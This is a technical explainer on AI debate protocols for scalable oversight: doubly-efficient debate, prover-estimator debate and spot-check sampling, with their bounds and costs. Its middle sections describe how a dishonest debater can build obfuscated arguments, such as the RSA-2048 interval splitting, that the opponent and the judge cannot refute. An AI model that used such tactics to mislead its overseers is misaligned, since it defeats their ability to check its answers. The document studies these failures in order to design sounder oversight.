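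*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves a version of this theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof confirms that the protocol gives the right answer with the required probability. It counts each party's oracle queries but not the rest of its running time. It takes the random draws from outside the debate and defines *K* for one input at a time, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Its constants also differ from those in the paper, and the paper advises readers to trust the formalised ones if in doubt. The Lean proof therefore supports the theorem but not the figure of 20 million. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) still gives the protocol with the original *d* and *r*.

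The published constants are much larger than they need to be. As Irving explained in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), the success probabilities only need to exceed 1/2. Setting *d* = 20*K* in the same proof would still let the honest side win at least 59% of debates when the answer is "yes" and 55% when it is "no", and *r* would fall to about 354,000 for *K* = 1. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound on averages, would reduce *r* further to about 59,000. At a minute each, that many answers would take about half a year of full-time work.

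There is so much slack partly because the judge checks for very small lies. To raise a 1/3 chance of "yes" to 1/2, Alice has to misstate at least one probability by more than 1/(6*K*), which is 17 percentage points for *K* = 1. In the published protocol, the judge rules on gaps a hundred times smaller.

The growth with *K*² is harder to avoid, because detecting a lie half as large generally takes four times as many answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later proved that a judge can settle a debate by reading a logarithmic number of bits, but that result doesn't help here because it assumes answers without noise.

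For the contract, with 100 people per pair and *K* = 4, carrying out the whole plan by hand would take about 200 million answers. Under the published constants, a single disputed probability could take 318 million, so the debate would take more human effort than it saved. Setting *d* = 20*K* and using Hoeffding's inequality would reduce the 318 million to fewer than a million.

### Arguments that a person could have checked

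The original debate theorem covers all of PSPACE, including questions whose full working would be exponentially long. Doubly-efficient debate covers only computations of polynomial length, in which a person with enough time could have checked every step. If we ignore the oracle, these are problems in P, which the judge could in theory solve alone. The protocols make them practical to oversee by replacing millions of human judgements with one, or with a number that depends only on *K*.

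The model must also be able to write out the argument. The caffeine review meets this requirement because each decision to include or exclude a study can come with the relevant passage and a reason. A model that correctly predicts an illness from a medical scan may be unable to give such steps. Irving called the paper "just a baby step", and he, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras leave open whether some intermediate model could cover these cases while still guaranteeing the honest side a strategy it has enough computing power to carry out.

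In exchange, the restriction gives Bob a reliable way to find errors, since he can rerun any computation Alice claims to have carried out and compare the results. The theorem does not cover an argument whose flaw nobody can feasibly locate, because checking all of its steps would take too long.

The debaters also have to predict human opinion very accurately. In the proof for the published protocol with *K* = 1, an honest Alice estimates each probability to within 1/1200, less than a tenth of a percentage point. If she says 75% when the true share is 75.3%, and Bob objects, she loses more than 98% of the time, even though she meant to tell the truth. The looser *d* = 20*K* would allow an error of about 0.6 percentage points.

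In theory, Alice reaches this accuracy by querying the oracle repeatedly. For a plan with a million judgements, she would need about 80 million simulated opinions per judgement. A model that could state the probabilities directly would avoid most of this work, but its probabilities would still have to be accurate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that the assumption may overestimate what AI models can do, and ask whether debate could work if the debaters knew human judgement only approximately.

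Sampling more people averages out random disagreement but not a bias that most of them share. If three-quarters of raters wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, an honest Alice has to report 3/4.

Chen and colleagues need only one prover and a number of queries proportional to 1/ε if changing a fraction ε of the oracle's replies does not change the answer.

### Solutions supplied with a witness

So far the researcher has supplied the plan for the caffeine review, and the debate is only about whether Alice carried it out properly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also consider a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students and leaves the plan to the model. Alice then proposes a plan and justifies each step. The plan and its justification serve as the witness, as the factor 83 did in the question about 8,051.

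The debate then uses the same protocols, but the disputed computation now first checks that each step of the plan and its justification are clearly correct, then carries out the plan. Bob might object that "at least six weeks" is an arbitrary cut-off, or that Alice misapplied it to a particular study. In either case, the judge asks people about that one point.

The judge still needs only a constant number of human judgements when the answers are fixed, and on the order of *K*² when they are noisy. The theorems cover problems in NP and its probabilistic counterpart, MA, when human judgements help to check the witness. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras regard these as arguably the most important problems for oversight, since they include cases where a model proposes a course of action and argues at length that it will have the desired effect.

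In the theorems, the time limit on the honest debaters starts only once they have the witness, so it excludes the work of finding a good plan, which may be far harder than defending one. If a sound plan exists but Alice fails to find it, she has nothing to defend and loses, even though the right answer was "yes".

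## Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find

In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can rerun Alice's whole computation and see where her record differs from it. Many arguments are too long to write out in full, and for these the debaters have to go back to splitting claims and disputing one part at a time. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in experiments with people that a dishonest debater can exploit this format by making an argument that both sides know is flawed, even though neither can find the flaw.

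### The experiments with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people play the AI models in debates. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how debaters who understood physics argued before judges who did not, using questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means available. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

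The early free-text debates did not work reliably, even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or shifted the meaning of a phrase such as "the iceberg", which might or might not include the air inside. In response, the team made debaters dispute one narrow claim at a time and introduced cross-examination.

Another tactic survived these changes. Barnes was arguing both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction they squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressures differ and so the distances do too. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but she could not identify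 the faulty step, even though she had made the argument herself.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct what they called obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. *Debate update* gives examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each, they saw no easier way to find the mistake than to read every step. The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument.

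Their recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. Suppose Alice must defend a false claim *F*. She picks a statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false. Otherwise the second is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. Alice can split each claim again in the same way, using a new statement. After 20 rounds, the argument has 1,048,576 steps and only one is false, so Bob is very unlikely to find it by guessing.

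The experiments are stronger evidence that people can build such arguments than that the arguments would defeat a skilled opponent. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments and judged by eye that the flaws were hard to find, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find them.

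### A factor that nobody can find

Factoring gives a cleaner example, because a fast test can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is composite. A computer can find this remainder with 12 squarings and a few doublings, but the result does not reveal the factors, 83 and 97. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this idea, works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

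RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime.

1. Every composite number has a factor no larger than its square root. Alice divides the range from 2 to the square root into *q* intervals, say ten, and claims that none of them contains a factor.
2. Bob has run the fast test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. He cannot tell which, so he picks an interval at random.
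3. Alice divides that interval into ten and makes ten more claims of the same kind.
4. After about 308 rounds a single number remains. The judge finds that it does not divide RSA-2048, and Alice wins.

Bob succeeds only if he guesses right in every round, with a probability of about one in 10³⁰⁸. Everything the judge checked was true. Alice has also run the fast test and knows that one of her first ten claims is false, but she can't tell which one any better than Bob can.

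Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular lie would succeed in practice. Bob could explain the fast test and its fairly short proof, and the judge could see that a flaw in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The physics arguments they discuss are more troubling because the honest and dishonest ones look alike.

The example also depends on factoring being hard, an assumption that needed rechecking after new results in 2026. In September, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of a 270-digit number, found with Anthropic's model Claude. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, still listed this as the largest number factored on 1 December and estimated that factoring RSA-2048 by the same method would be about 35 billion times harder. Theoretical progress has been faster. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾*,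 proved that an algorithm without randomness can factor an *n*-bit number in 2ⁿᐟᵏ steps, up to a constant factor, for every *k*. The best previous bound for such algorithms was about 2ⁿᐟ⁵. The new bound is still not polynomial.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reports that Aaronson dismissed November rumours that a lab had a practical polynomial-time method for factoring. As far as is publicly known, neither debater could factor RSA-2048. If that changed, Alice could use a longer number, or another problem where a solution provably exists but is hard to find.

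### The premise that fails

The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE implies that the debater with the true answer has a winning strategy. Bob's strategy here is to pick the interval that contains the factor in every round. If he had unlimited computation, he would factor the number first and then choose correctly every time. Irving and colleagues accordingly state their result for debate "with optimal play". The theorem requires that a winning move exists and that the debater can compute it, but a limited Bob cannot compute it. The judge makes no mistake about the number in front of her.

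Lying takes Alice almost no computation, because she only has to write down the ends of some intervals, while Bob can refute the lie reliably only by factoring the number. Debate relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Cross-examination does not help, because it catches copies of Alice that contradict one another, and her copies can all consistently deny that whichever interval Bob names contains a factor.

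Giving Bob more computing power might be enough in milder cases. A reply in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of any request to find the best of something. Alice offers the best answer she has found so far, and developers could let Bob search for longer to see whether he finds a better one. With factoring, however, a moderate amount of extra work does not help him.

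Barnes and Christiano had known that real debaters would have limited computing power, but had hoped that a model's concepts would guide it through an argument far too long to write out, much as an expert goes straight to the weak point of a proposal. They now concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the probabilistic counterpart of NP, instead of PSPACE or NEXP. An expert's reasons for believing an answer may be structured very differently from any argument that a layperson could follow. In that case, the expert can be sure that the layperson's version contains a mistake without knowing where it is.

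### The same difficulty in amplification

A person using amplification could reach Alice's false conclusion without anyone intending to deceive. To find out whether RSA-2048 is prime, the person might ask ten copies of the model to each check one of ten intervals for a factor. The copies don't know, but "no" is the right answer for nine of the ten intervals. If all the copies say "no", the person concludes that the number is prime. The decomposition is logically valid, since ten true answers would settle the question. Spot checks far down the tree would almost never find an error.

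In a comment on *Debate update*, Barnes describes the general problem as a decomposition that includes questions the model cannot answer. The person cannot always distinguish such a decomposition from a good one without unpacking the entire tree. Amplification requires each subquestion to be simpler than its parent to avoid circular reasoning, but this requirement does not prevent the problem. A question about a smaller interval looks simpler, but it lacks the fast test that the original question had.

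### A second oracle for what models know

The problem can be stated formally using two oracles from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. *H* represents human judgement and *D* represents the model's intuition. Each can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". *D* gives the same answer as *H* whenever *H* answers "yes" or "no", and it also answers some questions to which *H* responds "I don't know". The setup also assumes that a long enough series of steps, each of which a person could judge, would reproduce any answer from *D*.

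Splitting would save a lot of work if *D* always knew the answer. Suppose Alice solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each relying on an answer from *D*, and justifying each answer to a person takes another 1,000 steps. The full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she justifies only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in all. With four such levels, she would write 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

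The saving disappears when *D* answers "I don't know". Alice can then make an obfuscated argument, meaning one in which she claims knowledge that neither model has. She gives a confident "yes" or "no" at each of her 1,000 steps, even though one of them is wrong. Bob gets the same "I don't know" from the oracle, so he cannot tell which step to dispute. To be sure of catching her, he has to go through the justifications for all 1,000, which again takes a million steps.

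The post suggests letting Bob test that claim by multiplying two large primes of his own and asking a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. If the copy fails, the debate can continue on Bob's question, whose answer he knows because he chose the primes. This works only if Bob can invent such questions together with their answers and Alice cannot tell them from the real ones.

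Bob cannot do this for some problems. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. If the task is to find an input that gives a stated output, Bob can pick an input, compute the output and pose that as his question. But if the task always demands the same output, such as all zeros, he cannot invent a question with a known answer without solving the hard problem himself. A commenter also objected that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". That would count against Alice only if Bob's question were known to be about as hard as the original, and according to the reply to the comment, nobody knew how to make this precise.

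### What a judge can do about such arguments

The judge could require the full argument, as the written-transcript protocol does. A reader of *Debate update* proposed this, and Barnes agreed that it would work for arguments short enough to write down. But it gives up the savings from splitting. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the debater would have to document how and why every piece of a large code change works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

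Another response is to distrust arguments that fail if any one of many steps is wrong. Bob could then win by pointing out that the argument is fragile, without finding the flaw. Prover-estimator debate turns this idea into a protocol. But honest arguments can be fragile too. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest argument trees for comparison, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step. Over dozens of steps, even doubts that small add up, as errors do in an amplification tree.

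Bob could also try to convince the judge that Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes expects this to be difficult when Bob's reason is experience, such as a feeling from working on many physics problems that Alice's approach makes things messy.

The remaining option is to accept that an honest debater cannot defend some true claims. This protects the judge from false arguments but sacrifices completeness. Barnes and Christiano consider that a serious loss, because they believe many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to pass. For instance, to defend a shortcut learned in training, a model would have to report how well the shortcut had worked on each part of the training data, which the model has no need to store. Such a model might give good advice that the protocol could never reward.

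### Barnes's view in 2025

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced their protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked why not, since the theorem suggests that the problem affects only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, she explained, but it is difficult to do this without also rejecting honest arguments. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in *Debate update*.

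Barnes is right that the theorem does not remove this difficulty, since it guarantees a win only for honest arguments that are robust enough. But it does show that Bob can resist a false argument without finding its flaw, using an amount of computation comparable to Alice's. This was not possible in the earlier recursive protocols.

Barnes saw two remaining reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build for arbitrary claims or because most things a model knows can be defended compactly and robustly. She thought it plausible that her own recipe would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know, and that the honest debaters in her experiments should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might detect whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one, as Bob's test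 questions were meant to do.

Irving agreed with her assessment and added that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes wanted new experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

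## Debate protocols for arguments that tolerate small errors

In the dispute over RSA-2048, Bob knew that one of Alice's ten intervals contained a factor but could not tell which. He could still have given each interval about a one-in-ten chance, and Alice knew nothing that would improve on that estimate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues build a protocol around answers of this kind. Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, so Bob wins if neither of them can find the flaw.

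They compare this to code review. A reviewer often cannot find the bug in a large code change, but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. A careful programmer can supply enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if no single test proves it. A programmer who has put everything into one giant function probably can't supply such tests, so the reviewer can reasonably doubt the code without identifying a bug.

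### Splits, probabilities and payments

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers "yes" or "no" to the question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw with Bob's probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice receives a small payment if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* sub-claims. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim.
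3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. These figures imply a probability for each sub-claim on its own and, through the rule, a new probability for the claim.
4. If the new probability is higher than the old one and Alice said "too low", she gains, on average, in proportion to the difference. If she named the wrong direction, she loses as much. "About right" costs her nothing and earns her nothing.
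5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that sub-claim.
6. After *d* splits, the judge rules on the one claim that is left. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the ruling and whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The payments grow by a fixed factor ρ each round and reach a maximum of 1 when the judge rules.

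Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, a majority of three studies decides the answer, and all three support the claim. There is only one split, and ρ is 1.5. The opening draw is worth up to 0.44, the consistency check up to 0.67 and the judge's ruling up to 1. Alice answers truthfully, says "too low" whenever Bob's figure is below the truth, and picks the study where his figure is furthest off.

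| Bob's probabilities | Opening draw | Consistency check | Judge's ruling | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim, 100% for each study | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 10% for the claim, 100% for each study | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 10% for the claim, 40% for each study | 0.04 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Bob loses 0.60 by lying, whether he corrects the lie at the split or leaves it for the judge. To stay consistent with his 10% figure, he has to say that in 90% of cases at most one study holds up, so he can put the three studies at no more than 40% each. Spreading the error over the studies shrinks it from 90 percentage points to 60, a factor of 1.5, but the payments grow by the same factor. He does best by telling the truth from the start, and even then Alice earns 0.44.

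### ρ-stability and the 2026 correction

This example works because ρ matches the amount by which Bob can dilute an error. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for every sub-claim is within δ of the truth, the probability he implies for the conclusion is within ρδ of the truth. With *M* for the rule, *z*\* for the true answers to the sub-claims and *z* for answers drawn from Bob's probabilities,

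P[*M*(*z*) ≠ *M*(*z*\*)] ≤ ρ · max P[*z*ᵢ ≠ *z*ᵢ\*]

where the maximum is over the sub-claims, and the inequality has to hold for every way Bob could distribute his probabilities.

The 2025 version of the paper defined stability by limiting the effect of changes in conditional probabilities (the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to the ones before it), which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired it in the July 2026 version, which they co-wrote. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each sub-claim on its own).

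Suppose Bob is wrong by 10 percentage points about each of the three studies. If the conditional probabilities are all within 10 points of the truth, the errors can rarely coincide, and the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If only the marginal probabilities are within 10 points, Bob can make the studies fail in pairs, and the majority is wrong up to 15% of the time. Under the original definition, ρ could therefore be less than 1, and the 2025 theorem assumed a value of 1/2, so errors shrank up the tree. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any split whose conclusion depends on its sub-claims, because Bob can always make the decisive errors coincide. Errors can then grow at every level, and the theorem limits only their rate of growth.

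The factoring dispute shows another danger of conditional probabilities. In the 2025 protocol, a random draw settled the sub-claims one after another, and Alice could challenge Bob's probability for a sub-claim given the earlier draws. Suppose the draw places the factor of RSA-2048 in the third interval. Bob must then be certain that the seventh interval does not contain it, although the factor is as likely to be there as before. Alice can challenge his probability for the seventh interval as "too high" and gain 10 points on average without knowing where the factor is. Bob's marginal probability for that interval stays at 90%, whatever the draw.

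Li and colleagues illustrate stability with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 studies, so 50 make a majority. If Alice says that 66 support the claim and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. For a majority vote, ρ is the number of studies that Alice counts in favour, divided by the smallest number she must be wrong about if the claim is false. Here it is 66/17, or roughly 4.

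| Studies in favour, out of 99 | Number that must be wrong if the conclusion is | ρ | ρ¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | about 930 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | about 13,000 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | about 780,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | about 4.2 billion |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 10¹⁷ |

With 50 studies in favour, each one is decisive. Adding studies doesn't help if the proportion in favour stays the same, since 660 out of 990 gives a ρ of 4 again. The last column shows what ten such levels require, which matters for the sampling protocol below.

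### Estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth

When Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, Bob assigns this a probability of almost zero because of the fast primality test. He then says that exactly one of her ten intervals contains a factor, with each equally likely. His probabilities are consistent, and they give each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks an interval and says that 90% is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the tenth time, so she gains nothing on average over many such numbers. If she splits the interval again, Bob assigns 99% to each of the smaller ones, and she still gains nothing on average.

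Bob's task is harder when Alice knows something about where the flaws are. Suppose Alice is a model defending a code change, and she has learned that functions that handle dates fail more often than Bob's probabilities imply. She could keep choosing those functions and saying that his probabilities are too high. But Bob can use the same observation to correct them, because the theorem lets him use whatever Alice uses to make her choices.

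The proof that Bob can always do this starts from a crude estimator and improves it.

1. Bob begins by giving all 2^*q* combinations of sub-claims the same probability.
2. The procedure looks for a test that can distinguish answers drawn from Bob's probabilities from the true answers, with an average advantage of at least δ. The test may consult Alice's strategy only a few times.
3. If there is such a test, the procedure shifts Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction that the test indicates, and goes back to step 2.

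A standard result about gradient descent limits the number of shifts to roughly 2^*q*/δ². After that, no test of this kind can distinguish Bob's answers from the truth, a property that Dwork, Kim, Reingold and colleagues introduced in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). Alice's payment in a round is also a test of this kind, so she can gain at most about δ per round.

Nobody could run this procedure on a hard problem, because step 2 compares Bob's answers with the true ones, and finding those may take exponential time. The finished Bob doesn't need the true answers, since the shifts are built into him. The theorem therefore shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but training has to find him. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that training did not find him in its tests. AISI suspects that any such construction needs exponential time. Its open problems include proving this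 and finding assumptions under which a polynomial-time construction might exist.

### The bounds and their size

For completeness, suppose Alice can find a ρ-stable split at every level and knows the right answer to every sub-claim. Then an honest Alice earns on average at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1)

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The proof generalises the caffeine example. Any error Bob makes at the top costs him something as soon as he corrects it, and each split can dilute it by no more than the factor by which the payments grow.

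For soundness, every strategy of Alice's has a Bob who holds her average payoff to

P[Alice's answer is right]/ρ^(*d*+1)

plus a small amount for each round that he can reduce with more computation. This holds even if her splits are unstable and her sub-claims are obfuscated. To limit her gain to δ in a round, Bob needs a circuit whose size is at most on the order of *q* · 2^(3*q*)/δ², where each gate may call on Alice's strategy.

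The margin between honesty and lying is small. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 10, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4¹¹ (about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷), while the judge's final ruling can change her payoff by as much as 1. A developer would have to detect a difference of about one part in four million among payoffs that vary far more than that.

The factor 2^(3*q*) arises because Bob keeps a probability for every combination of sub-claims. It is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten and about 2.5 × 10⁸⁹ for 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *q* to stay constant as problems grow, and Alice could not present 99 studies in a single split.

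The upper bound on Bob's size is large even when each claim has only three sub-claims. With three unanimous studies at each of ten levels, ρ is 1.5 and the honest payoff is about 0.012. To keep Alice's combined gains below that, δ has to be about 0.001, which puts the bound above a billion, ignoring constant factors. Alice's entire tree has only 59,049 leaves, so checking them all would take less computation. Each further level multiplies the number of leaves by 3 and the bound by a little more than 2.25, so the bound does fall below the number of leaves, but only for much deeper trees. The bound may be loose, and AISI asks whether researchers can remove any of its factors or show that it is tight.

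### What both debaters have to know

For completeness, the argument must be stable, and Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim that could come up. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Irving explained that without the second condition, stability would be easy to achieve and worthless. Anyone could extend a problem to points in a finite field, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE, and obtain any amount of independent evidence for any claim. But no model can answer questions about those points, such as how a lawyer would judge a draft in which *x* is 37.

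Soundness also depends on Bob knowing what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice can see the flaw and Bob can't, Irving replied that the theorem assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He added that developers could also let Bob read Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a different or stronger model than Bob, he expects there to be arguments that Bob cannot resist.

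Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, raised the problem of a biased judge who finds pleasant claims probable and unpleasant ones improbable. Because Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which one reaches the judge, she can arrange them so that the judge's opinions are inconsistent, then catch Bob either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem. It would make the answer wrong even if people worked through the whole tree, and a protocol that only speeds up that work does not correct the bias.

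It is an open question how many of a model's true beliefs have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving point to independent evidence as a source of stability, and the 2025 paper proved that enough of it makes any efficiently checkable argument stable in the original sense. The paper also warned that the judge cannot test for independence by asking more questions. Three studies that share a data set may look like three pieces of evidence but fail together, and the corrected definition guards against this. Pfau proposed testing the question with debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof, but he found it unclear what independent evidence would look like in that setting. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of knowledge without a compact and stable argument: a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated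 texts.

### Choosing a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues have since replaced Bob's probabilities with a rule for spot checks. Their protocol covers the same class of problems and is simple enough to analyse in a page.

1. Alice splits the claim and states a definite answer to each sub-claim. She loses at once if these answers don't imply the conclusion she is defending.
2. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above the limit ρ, Alice loses.
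3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favouring the ones that matter more, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.
4. After *d* splits, the judge checks the one claim that remains. Alice wins if her answer was right.

The measure of sensitivity in step 2 comes from query complexity, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is the fractional block sensitivity of the split. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes it equivalently as the largest total weight that can be placed on the sensitive blocks if the blocks containing any given sub-claim have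 a combined weight of at most 1. Li and colleagues showed that bounding this quantity by ρ is the same as requiring ρ-stability.

Each of the 66 favourable studies gets a weight of 1/17, and the other 33 get none. Bob therefore picks one of the 66 at random, and if Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a study she has wrong. In general, if the conclusion is false, the sub-claims Alice has wrong form a sensitive block. This block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of her errors with probability at least 1/ρ. If Alice says that 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive and win without looking at any of them.

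Over *d* levels, Bob follows an error to the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 10, that is about one in a million, so he needs about 4.8 million runs for a 99% chance of catching a false claim. The full tree has 99¹⁰ leaves, almost 19 trillion times the number of runs. With three unanimous studies per split, about 265 runs would give the same chance, and the full tree would have 59,049 leaves.

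A person who spent a minute ruling at the end of each of the 4.8 million runs would need 80,000 hours, or about 41 years of full-time work. Bob could instead make the runs privately against copies of Alice, predict the rulings himself and bring only a failed claim to the judge. This would work as long as the copies answer consistently and Bob predicts the judge well, which doubly-efficient debate also assumes.

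Bob has to understand how the argument about caffeine fits together, but he doesn't have to judge whether its parts are true. He can therefore be much weaker than Alice and no longer has to know what she knows. His task is so small that a program could do it if everybody agreed on the rule for combining answers. Li and colleagues note that ε-robust computations, which need only one prover, have a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε.

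### Arguments in which every step must be right

Alice can defend any claim that a person could check in *T* steps by repeatedly halving the written record. The conclusion needs both halves, and an error in either one reverses it, so each has a weight of 1 and ρ is 2. There are log₂ *T* levels. The number of runs is therefore about

2^(log₂ *T*) = *T*

and Bob saves nothing. This is the same as his chance of following Alice's error when he picked halves at random in the dispute over the primes. Larger pieces make no difference. If Alice splits the record into ten parts, ρ is 10 and there are fewer levels, but the product is still *T*.

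Barnes observed in the same discussion that the original definition of stability excluded all such arguments, including any proof that needs every step to be right. The corrected definition admits them, with ρ equal to the number of parts, but the work required rises accordingly. The claim "No two clauses in this contract conflict" has a sensitivity of 1,999,000 if Alice lists the pairs. The opposite claim takes little work to defend. If Alice says that exactly one pair conflicts, her conclusion depends on that pair alone, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob goes straight to that pair.

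AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a model might have to interpret a vague question before gathering evidence, and a wrong interpretation would make all the evidence irrelevant. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that everyone already knows the answer at such points, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Sampling can handle a few unstable points. A split into "the interpretation is right" and "the evidence supports the answer" has a ρ of 2. Because the sensitivities of the levels multiply, one such split only doubles the number of runs, but twenty in a row would multiply it by about a million.

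### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

Prover-estimator debate is sound on average over the questions that the developers draw for training, so Bob's probabilities may be badly wrong on a rare kind of contract as long as Alice can't profit from this overall. Li and colleagues' theorem holds for each question separately, so a lawyer with one contract to approve can rely on it directly.

The protocols also differ in the equilibrium they guarantee. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice commits first, and nearly all questions have stable arguments that she can answer, she answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium. Alice has to commit first because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers. If she later changes her strategy, Bob's probabilities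 may no longer pass her tests, so training would have to let him adapt each time she learns something new.

A dominant strategy is one that does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. If Alice has an argument within the limit and can answer its sub-claims, honesty is dominant for her because she is certain to win every run. Li and colleagues say honesty is also dominant for Bob, but in a single run, a Bob who happened to know where Alice puts her errors could beat random sampling by checking those places directly. After enough runs, random sampling catches a false claim with near certainty against any Alice, so no other strategy can do noticeably better.

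| | Prover-estimator debate | Fractional block sensitivity debate |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Give probabilities that Alice cannot improve on | Measure sensitivity and sample a sub-claim |
| Questions covered by soundness | An average over the training questions | Every question |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice committing first | Dominant strategies |
| Knowledge Bob needs | Whatever Alice uses to make her choices | The rule for combining answers |
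| Main cost | Bob's size, up to about *q* · 2^(3*q*)/δ² per round | About ρ^*d* runs |

Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to reach in training. That seems plausible, since neither player's best strategy depends on the other's. But with ρ = 4 and *d* = 10, a lying Alice may still have only a one-in-a-million chance of losing a single run. If developers rewarded her run by run, her incentive to be honest would be about as weak as in prover-estimator debate. To strengthen it, they would have to run many debates on the same question and penalise her for losing any of them.

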